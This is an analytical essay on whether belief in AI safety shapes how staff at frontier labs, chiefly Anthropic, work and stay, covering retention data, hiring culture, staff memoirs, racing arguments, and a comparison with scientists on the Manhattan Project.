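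A biologist who publishes gains a reputation, but preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who took a better-paid job elsewhere. Stern's method of comparing job offers made to the same person would work well for AI labs, since many researchers hold offers from two or three of them at once. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the labs can tell whether researchers who believe in the mission give up any pay to work on it.

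### What the retention figures show

The best-known figures on who stays come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that drew them from LinkedIn data. In 2025 it estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

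SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) credits the mission, arguing that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. The firm prepared the article with Nick Lewis, who led recruitment for sales and marketing at Anthropic, and it is closer to promotion than to research.

The retention figures are only weak evidence that a safety mission keeps people at a lab. Google DeepMind isn't known for screening recruits on their beliefs about AI risk, yet it kept 78 percent of its employees, compared with Anthropic's 80 percent. Among 200 employees, that is a difference of four people. OpenAI also has a stated mission to benefit humanity, but its retention rate was closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's.

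Money could explain much of Anthropic's retention rate. Tech company employees usually receive their shares over several years and lose the rest if they leave. Anthropic's shares were rising fast, so leaving early was expensive whatever a person thought about AI risk. The 80 percent figure also covers people who had joined by mid-2023, when the company was small and still drew heavily on the AI safety community.

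The ratios of moves also depend on the sizes of the labs. If one lab has 6,000 employees and another has 600, and 1 percent of each lab's staff leave for the other, 60 people move to the smaller lab and 6 move to the larger one. The ratio is ten to one, although the two labs are equally attractive. A small lab that is hiring quickly will look unusually attractive in any such count.

SignalFire also reports that 88 percent of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, compared with 95 percent of those offered jobs in sales and marketing. If people were drawn mainly by a belief that AI is dangerous, researchers would probably have accepted more often. However, they may have had more competing offers.

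Figures for 2026 are even less reliable. 虎嗅网's *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Anthropic's voluntary departure rate at 1 percent. That figure is hard to verify, and if it is right, it probably reflects the months before the company's shares were listed, when staff had a strong financial reason to stay.

### How Anthropic tests and teaches belief

Anthropic gives candidates for every job a "culture interview". Lewis told SignalFire that the company would turn away even outstanding people who did not feel strongly about its mission and values. 机器之心's *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026) repeats a sample question from *TIME* magazine: would the candidate accept their shares becoming worthless if Anthropic decided not to release a product because it could not ensure the product was safe?

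The question is a good one because it describes the kind of sacrifice that would count as safety-relevant conduct. But saying yes requires no sacrifice, and anyone who has read about the company knows which answer is expected. The question may do more good later, because an employee who has said yes, and knows that colleagues did too, may find it easier to propose a delay.

Ivan Vendrov recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that when he was joining the company in late 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. He could not quite tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he agreed.

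A pledge like this is better evidence of belief than anything said in an interview, if people are free to refuse it. But those who pledge still have reason to care about the share price. Someone with shares worth $9 million who has pledged two-thirds will keep $3 million and give away $6 million. If a delayed launch halves the price, they lose $1.5 million and their charities lose $3 million. Generous employees may therefore feel that a high share price is good for the world as well as for them.

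People who join hear a great deal about the mission. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, writes essays and long internal memos, and twice a month he gives the whole staff a talk that employees jokingly call a "Dario Vision Quest". In a 2022 memo he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30 percent. A hiring manager told one unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

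The Post named three beliefs that Anthropic staff treat as obvious: that AI surpassing humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. None of them is a rule for when an engineer should stop, and the first two are at least as likely to make people hurry as to make them slow down. In the terms Oppenheim and colleagues used for armed groups, these beliefs are ideology rather than doctrine, although the company's written safety policies come closer to doctrine.

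The talks make it harder to tell whether staff who worry about AI arrived worried or became worried at the lab. A lab could find out by asking new recruits about their beliefs in their first week and again a year later, and by keeping track of those who left in between.

### Two people who joined

Vendrov, who had a junior role at Anthropic, reconstructed the conversations in his memoir from memory and warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. The memoir is therefore an account of one man's experience rather than of the company as a whole, but it is unusually detailed about how belief affected ordinary working life.

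Vendrov had another offer, a two-month contract on OpenAI's governance team, and was leaning towards it. He changed his mind during a talk with one of Anthropic's co-founders, who told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov already cared about making AI go well, and both jobs would have let him work on it, so confidence in a particular person seems to have decided the matter.

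At lunch one day at Anthropic, someone said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk" (existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them were there because they thought the technology was really cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Moskos's soldiers in Vietnam would have laughed at anyone who made a patriotic speech, whereas people at Anthropic found it awkward to mention a lack of conviction. A staff survey might therefore overstate how many are there for the cause.

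Within about a month, Vendrov was losing motivation. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic's models could do the most good, but found that the company had already chosen uses such as automating customer support so that it could earn revenue, raise money and train bigger models. Besley and Ghatak describe this kind of mismatch. Vendrov did not slow down, however. His colleagues were brilliant and the leaders took criticism well, so he decided that he should be more open-minded and work harder on his arguments.

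One researcher told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work more hours, so that he could do those projects as well as what the company needed. Under that arrangement, a researcher's conviction adds to his total effort without taking time away from the company's priorities. This is only one manager's advice, but it illustrates how a mission might make a lab faster while adding only a little safety work.

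Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. Before starting at Anthropic, he wrote publicly that the kind of technology it builds had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that the company itself might play an important part in that, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

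He gave several reasons for going anyway. He thought his background suited the work on Claude's character, and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had written about from a distance. He thought Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, though he was unsure. He also thought it would be acceptable to work there even if the company did harm overall, as long as his own work did good. Anthropic's attitude to safety made him more comfortable joining it than he would have been joining some of its rivals.

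A safety mission can therefore recruit even people who think the company may be dangerous. To protect his judgement, Carlsmith arranged to keep writing freely about AI and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his colleagues. If he found he could not write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He decided to accept shares for the time being, partly to give the money away and partly for his own freedom and family, and acknowledged that the money could bias him.

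Carlsmith had the impression that he worried considerably more than the typical Anthropic employee or member of its leadership about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The shared ideology may be less uniform than talk of a cult suggests. People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what the danger is and how much should be sacrificed to reduce it.

### From forty people to five thousand

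When Vendrov started, about forty people worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By November 2026 the company employed more than 5,000. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the typical Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months. He inferred this from the company's age and growth, not from its records, but the company's headcount makes it plausible. Olson put the staff at roughly 2,000 at the start of 2026, so even if nobody left, at least 3,000 of the 5,000 people there in November must have arrived during the year.

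The culture interview can't prevent dilution by itself. Suppose that 90 percent of applicants who believe in the mission pass it, along with 30 percent of everyone else. If 80 of every 100 applicants are believers, 72 believers and 6 others pass, so 92 percent of those who pass are believers. If the company becomes rich and famous and only 20 of every 100 applicants are believers, 18 believers and 24 others pass. Believers then make up only 43 percent of those who pass, even though the interview is as strict as before.

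Rapid hiring also changes who does the interviewing. Lewis told SignalFire that interviewers needed training and at least 30 days at the company, so some of the people judging whether a candidate fits the culture may be new to it themselves. A lab that more than doubles its staff in a year while launching new models has no pauses to absorb new hires, as the German army had for its replacements.

Growth may also change how a lab rewards people. In Besley and Ghatak's model, employees who don't share the mission need larger bonuses, so a lab with fewer believers has to rely more on bonuses. If it ties them to launches and benchmark scores, everyone has more reason to do capability work, including the believers who would have worked without bonuses.

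Newer staff may also have more to lose from caution. Kedrosky pointed out that people who joined early may hold shares from when the price was low, while later recruits received theirs at much higher prices. If the share price halved, an early employee could still be very rich, but someone who joined in the autumn of 2026 might lose most of the expected reward.

Outsiders should therefore be wary of predicting how Anthropic's current staff will behave from what the founders and first recruits believed. This doesn't prove that a larger Anthropic is less careful. Five thousand people can include far more safety researchers than forty could, and a large company can afford procedures and outside checks that a small one cannot.

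### Cause, colleagues or money

People who stay at a lab and work hard may do so for the cause, for their colleagues or for the money. They behave the same way whatever their motive while the lab is growing, its staff are brilliant and its shares are rising. The following simplified cases show how their behaviour differs when something goes wrong.

| What happens | Someone there for the cause | Someone there for colleagues | Someone there for the money |
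|---|---|---|---|
| The lab delays a model for safety and its shares fall | Stays, and approves | Stays | Objects, or looks for another job |
| The lab drops a safety commitment | Objects, and may leave | Stays if the team stays | Stays |
| Close teammates leave for a rival | Stays unless the rival seems safer | Follows them | Compares the offers |
| Employees can sell their shares | Stays | Stays | May sell and leave |

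Real people have mixed motives. Vendrov cared about the cause, trusted a co-founder and admired his colleagues. Carlsmith gave weight to the mission, what he could learn and his own security.

There is very little to put in such a table for the other labs, because no comparable public survey seems to exist of why people work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Even Altman's memo about missionaries appealed to pay as well as to the cause. Employees of all three labs signed the July letter, which shows that those employees worry about AI but not why they took their jobs.

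Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 brought the situation in the last row of the table closer. On the day trading began, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate by the investment platform Hill.com that about 600 people at the company now each hold shares worth more than $100 million.

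A wave of departures would not necessarily mean that money had kept people there. An employee with $100 million can also afford to act on their convictions by paying for safety research elsewhere or campaigning for regulation, and one who stays may be waiting for the share price to rise. What people do after leaving will be more informative than how many leave. Someone who sells their shares and funds independent testing of AI models was probably not there only for the money.

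## The belief that staying ahead is itself safety work

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he thought that the kind of technology it builds might destroy humanity's future, and that the company was probably still doing more good than harm. People who hold both views usually rely on an argument like this one:

- Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
- It matters a great deal who builds it first.
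- We are more careful than the others who might.
- So our lead makes the world safer.

A researcher who believes that staying ahead is itself safety work can count a better model as a contribution to safety. In the two-task model, that belief had the same effect as higher pay for capability work.

### What would have to be true

Even if powerful AI is bound to arrive eventually, one more company working on it could bring it years closer. So the claim that it is coming anyway justifies a lab's work only if that work hardly changes when it arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. But he also called on the industry to slow down and acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so he evidently thinks companies can affect the pace.

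Who builds AI first matters most if careful developers can make it much safer than careless ones can. If making AI safe is easy, nearly anyone will manage it, and if nobody knows how, a careful lab will fail too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods.

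The 2025 forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* attributes to Anthropic the view that aligning superhuman AI is "probably not that hard", while misuse by totalitarian regimes is fairly likely and very bad. On that view, it matters who leads because the leader would control the AI. Someone who mainly fears that nobody will be able to control it has less reason to care who is first.

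A lab's claim to be more careful than its rivals can become false simply because the rivals become more careful. The claim also has to stay true during the race, when caution puts the lab at the greatest disadvantage.

Finally, the lead must be long enough to be useful, the lab's managers must be willing to use it for safety, and hurrying must not add more danger than the lead removes. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a rival builds powerful AI first and 10 percent if the careful lab does, and that racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first from zero to 40 percent. Racing then lowers the risk by 0.4 × (20 − 10) = 4 percentage points. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than 4 points of risk whoever wins, the careful lab has made the world more dangerous.

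Racing makes the world safer only if p(r − c) is greater than h, where p is how much racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first, r is the risk if a rival wins, c is the risk if the careful lab wins, and h is the risk added by hurrying. If rivals are only 2 points more dangerous than the careful lab and p is 0.4, racing reduces risk by just 0.8 points before counting h, and a small added risk from hurrying would cancel that.

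### Three labs and one argument

Shane Legg was already worried that advanced AI could destroy humanity when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014.

The following year Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI a few months later. But a lab can believe that a careful developer should lead without insisting on being that developer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to success first.

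Some of OpenAI's safety researchers became its strongest advocates of bigger models. In her book on the company, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei wanted a language model good enough for people to give it meaningful feedback about human values. He argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to gain more lead time. He and his colleagues later came to distrust OpenAI's leaders and founded Anthropic.

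OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Both groups may have been right to think they were more careful, but each also added a competitor. Hao found that Google's leaders did not fully commit to large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, which casts doubt on the claim that AI was coming anyway. Somebody would probably have scaled up these models eventually, because Google had published the underlying design in 2017, but a delay of even a few years could have given safety researchers much more time.

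### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after resigning, Zarkesh published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which explains how the argument for staying ahead can change what a lab does even if everyone there is sincere.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later it came to think it desirable to push towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human work. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then anything that keeps it ahead looks altruistic, and anything that might put it behind needs an exceptionally good reason. Zarkesh was disturbed by how good that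 reason had to be, and thought competition had also led Anthropic to weaken its safety policies.

Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because it justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. In the formula above, a better opinion of rivals makes r − c smaller, which weakens the safety case for racing. Zarkesh felt this incentive personally too, and recognised the extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving.

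Anthropic's founders have a company to justify, which gives them an incentive to distrust OpenAI's leaders. That does not make the distrust mistaken, and they felt it before the company existed. But the incentive could stop them from noticing if OpenAI changed. Zarkesh thinks it has changed, and points to OpenAI's decision to publish its models' *perplexity* losses. These figures show how well a model predicts text, and labs normally guard them closely. Zarkesh called the decision an act of good faith that could help labs agree on a common pace, but warned that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to work in its favour.

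In the letter, Zarkesh describes Amodei as driven by "immense care for the world", says that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and does not accuse the company of hypocrisy. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making the public aware of the risks. Zarkesh also praises it for making meaningful sacrifices by bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety work.

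Even so, Zarkesh finds it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect. In this account, Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by helping Chinese developers through *distillation* (training a model on another model's output). Its suspicion of competitors and of China also made cooperation harder. But Zarkesh does not want Anthropic to disappear, and thinks it could now do a lot of good if it stopped basing its case on the faults of others.

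Zarkesh was well placed to see how people at Anthropic reasoned but less able to measure how much the company accelerated its rivals, and the letter gives no estimate. The recent sacrifices show that the company will sometimes accept falling behind. Zarkesh's views hardened during hundreds of conversations with safety advocates, journalists and people at other labs, who may have had shared biases of their own.

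### What a lab would do with its lead

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers a plan from the company's actions. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause to "burn its lead" on alignment research, using up its advantage over rivals to work on safety. After that, it would let AI improve itself very rapidly and gamble on a *pivotal act*, a decisive step that would end the danger from other people's AI.

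CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed but begins with six points in its defence:

- Making humanity lastingly safe is very hard, and few other plans cover the whole route.
- The strategy might be the best available if there is hardly any risk of AI pursuing goals of its own.
- People today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to want power.
- Its models plainly misbehave less in everyday ways than OpenAI's do.
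- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices.

The main objection is that there may be hardly any lead to use for safety work. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. A lab that speeds up the race for years and then stops for three weeks does more harm than good, unless the pause is extraordinarily productive.

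Scott Alexander argues in *Against SURA* (2026) that staying ahead might itself be safety work. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but wants a plan in case governments don't agree to one. Without a pause, he thinks labs that take alignment seriously should get as far ahead as they can and stop together at the last safe moment. They could then use nearly superintelligent AI systems to do alignment research, so a month of research near the end could achieve more than a year now. He calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

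Alexander's version also shows why distrust matters. If two careful labs are a week apart and both are two months ahead of everyone else, the leader can pause for only a week alone but for two months if both labs pause together. If Anthropic refused to treat OpenAI as a possible partner, it could lose most of the time it was racing to gain.

Anthropic has not announced any plan for a pivotal act, and Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says he wants to change how the other companies behave.

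### The race to the top

Amodei calls this strategy the *race to the top*. A careful company at the frontier publishes safety methods that others can adopt, shows that responsible practices are affordable, and attracts good people who expect the same practices from its rivals. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice.

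In the example above, suppose the careful lab's influence lowers the risk its rivals pose from 20 percent to 18. A rival still has a 60 percent chance of being first, so this removes another 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points of risk. The race to the top can make the world safer even if Anthropic loses the race to be first. Amodei thinks it works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. His claim is more modest than an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included that comment in a list of criticisms in October 2026, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that one better.

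Amodei's story about recruits is plausible, but he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Better evidence comes from cases where outsiders can compare dates.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and an independent evaluation group, now called METR, had been promoting the idea. Anthropic probably influenced the other policies and may have hastened them, but similar ones would probably have appeared anyway. Companies can also copy weaker commitments, and Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework"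 alongside its main policy.

The outside evaluators Zarkesh mentions are a more recent case. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with access much like an employee's. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, included similar steps for the industry.

But Coxon's resignation also drew public attention to AI risk in September, and more than 1,100 lab employees had already asked the government for a way to slow down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile account, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours of his making it. They agreed so quickly that they were probably leaning that way already. Anthropic most likely deserves credit for putting a specific proposal in front of governments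 that wanted to do something. That is real influence, but it doesn't prove that rivals copied the proposal to compete for staff.

Anthropic has also followed OpenAI's lead. After OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate, though he argued that the measure was easy to game. A lab whose safety mission is less central to its identity can therefore set a careful example.

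Law would change rivals' behaviour more reliably, because they would have to comply. Amodei said in his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and had argued for a stronger version when regulation was unpopular. Lawmakers are probably more willing to believe a rule is workable when a leading company says it can comply.

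The same influence can also weaken the law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law.

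In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) was unsure whether it is right to build dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he thought that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

Anthropic's older argument is that serious safety research needs frontier models. That is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to such models, but a weaker reason for their employer to build the best one. Embedded evaluators can study a model that somebody else built, and a lab slightly behind the frontier can study most of what the leader can. However, access may depend on the goodwill of the company that owns the model, and outsiders can rarely change how that company trains its next one.

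### Recursive self-improvement in the share prospectus

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares, Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this, and that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

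Anthropic lists advancing AI capabilities, which staying ahead requires, among the dangers. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), six of the prospectus's nine safety risk factors concern the AI itself, including weapons development, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes a warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

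The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, considers this position indefensible. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it announced that it had signed a statement that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". Anthropic's position is consistent if rivals would build it anyway and would be less careful. According to Scientific American, the company wrote in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company may reasonably campaign for such a limit while keeping pace with its rivals.

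The prospectus can't show whether belief or profit drives the company. A company has to tell investors about competition and serious risks, whatever its staff believe. A company with no safety mission would also tell its investors, "We must close the loop before our rivals do."

### Does the mission make labs faster?

Anthropic's output has grown quickly. In a June post described by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude's share was over 90 percent, according to the prospectus. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Huxiu reports that annual revenue per employee rose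 from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026.

None of these figures directly measures capability progress. Eight times as much code does not mean models improve eight times as fast, since much of the code may be routine or needlessly long. The 26 percent figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as capability.

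The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the mission explains the growth. Revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year when Anthropic more than doubled its staff. The share of early believers must have fallen sharply, so conviction can't have grown fivefold. Better models and AI-written code are much more likely causes, and other labs have access to similar tools.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's safety justifications work because its people believe them. In a passage that Molly White copied into her public reading notes, *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, he adds that they think only they are sufficiently worried about superintelligence, and that this excuses one decision after another. By contrast, he thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because of internal conflict after ChatGPT. If he is right, a shared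 belief would save time by settling arguments, even if nobody worked longer hours.

Thompson's explanation fits the first half of 2026 better than what followed. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter. A company's culture doesn't usually change that fast, so model quality, computing power and luck must explain a good deal of who is ahead. OpenAI also lost several of its most safety-minded researchers to Anthropic in 2021 and still released ChatGPT the following year.

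Other developers move fast with little sign of a safety mission. Models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba are only months behind the best American ones, and neither company is known for recruiting people who fear an AI catastrophe. If these companies rely partly on distillation, as Zarkesh suggests, their progress shows that a company can follow quickly without such a mission, but not that it could lead without one.

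Many others are also interested in recursive self-improvement. The Information reported that OpenAI had sponsored a conference on the subject and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to pursue it. OpenAI also described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said racing towards it was risky.

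A lab can be fast without a safety mission, and there is no good evidence that a mission makes the same researchers much faster. The mission may have affected speed more by leading to the creation of Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI because of their fears about AI safety, and without those fears there would probably be one fewer frontier lab. Comparing how hard people work at different labs would not capture that effect.

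### Safety research that sells

The history of training from human feedback shows how a safety technique can speed up the race that its inventors feared.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which behaviour was better. A model learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to do what the model predicted people would prefer. They used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did, so the method took little enough human time to be practical.

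OpenAI later applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique, to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the technique improved answers more than making the model a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with a similar method, came out later that year and started the commercial race.

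The technique made models safer in some ways, such as by teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Someone else would have found a way to make language models useful anyway, because there was so much money in it. But its inventors can't take credit for the safety benefits without accepting some responsibility for the race that followed.

A more recent example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at cyberattacks. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held the model back for four months. Anthropic then released Fable, which Stratechery describes as a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. The work on guardrails reduced the danger of misuse and also turned a model that Anthropic was unwilling to sell into a product.

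Whether work on guardrails makes the world safer depends on what the company would have done without it. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, the guardrails were a clear gain. If it would have held the model back, the guardrails led to a powerful system reaching the public sooner, and probably encouraged rivals to hurry.

Profitable safety methods help the race to the top because rivals adopt them without persuasion. Every major lab now trains its models on human preferences in some form. But the spread of these methods is poor evidence of whether rivals would copy a precaution that loses money. It is also weak proof of a lab's influence, because profitable methods need the least influence to spread.

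## How committed people justify work that no longer serves the cause

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb reasoned that if they did not build it first, somebody worse would. They had Germany in mind, and people at frontier labs now reason the same way about their rivals. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but nearly all of the scientists carried on.

### The rival that had dropped out

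Seven members of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists had pressed for such a large project. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat shared that fear. He came with the British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and later explained his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

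In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this betrayed an ally that was losing thousands of soldiers every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told him he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

Rotblat didn't leave at once. He reasoned that if the Americans were taking this long, the Germans were unlikely to be first, but he couldn't be sure they wouldn't find a shortcut. So he kept working, unhappily, as he recalls in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He asked to leave only when he learned, late in the year, that Germany had given up on the bomb. In an obituary in *Retrospective*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

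According to Rotblat, the most common reason others stayed was curiosity. Scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some wanted to put off the debate until Japan surrendered, because the bomb might save many American lives by ending the war quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought even these people were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

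Saving American lives was a new cause, and people who believed in it were not necessarily deceiving themselves. Putting off the debate until after the test is harder to defend. The test took place on July 16, 1945, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6, so anyone who waited had three weeks to influence the decision.

Rotblat was writing forty years later, after a long career campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he can't have known what most of his colleagues felt. Some of them may not have known what he knew about Germany. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the European war. Their original reason for the work lasted until May 1945, more than four months after Rotblat sailed for Britain.

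Rotblat's colleagues could not learn much from his leaving either. Security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of being a spy. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

### Objections to using the bomb

On June 1, 1945, a government committee concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the Chicago laboratory, then led the group that wrote the memorandum named after him, which suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

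Franck and colleagues argued that if countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack might destroy the trust they needed to do so. If countries could not agree, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so it should delay that moment and increase its lead. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

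Even these objectors reasoned partly in terms of a race. They did not propose that the United States stop making bombs, and they thought one advantage of delay was having time to build a substantial stockpile.

Leo Szilard, another member of the group, had helped start the American effort in 1939. In early July he drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb at all in the current phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* reports that he collected 59 signatures for this version but rewrote it to gain wider support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signatures, including his own, and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

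Szilard wrote that America's lead in atomic power brought "the obligation of restraint". Many people at frontier labs also say that a lead is valuable because it allows restraint, but Szilard was asking his own side for restraint when it might have prolonged a war.

Truman did not see the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

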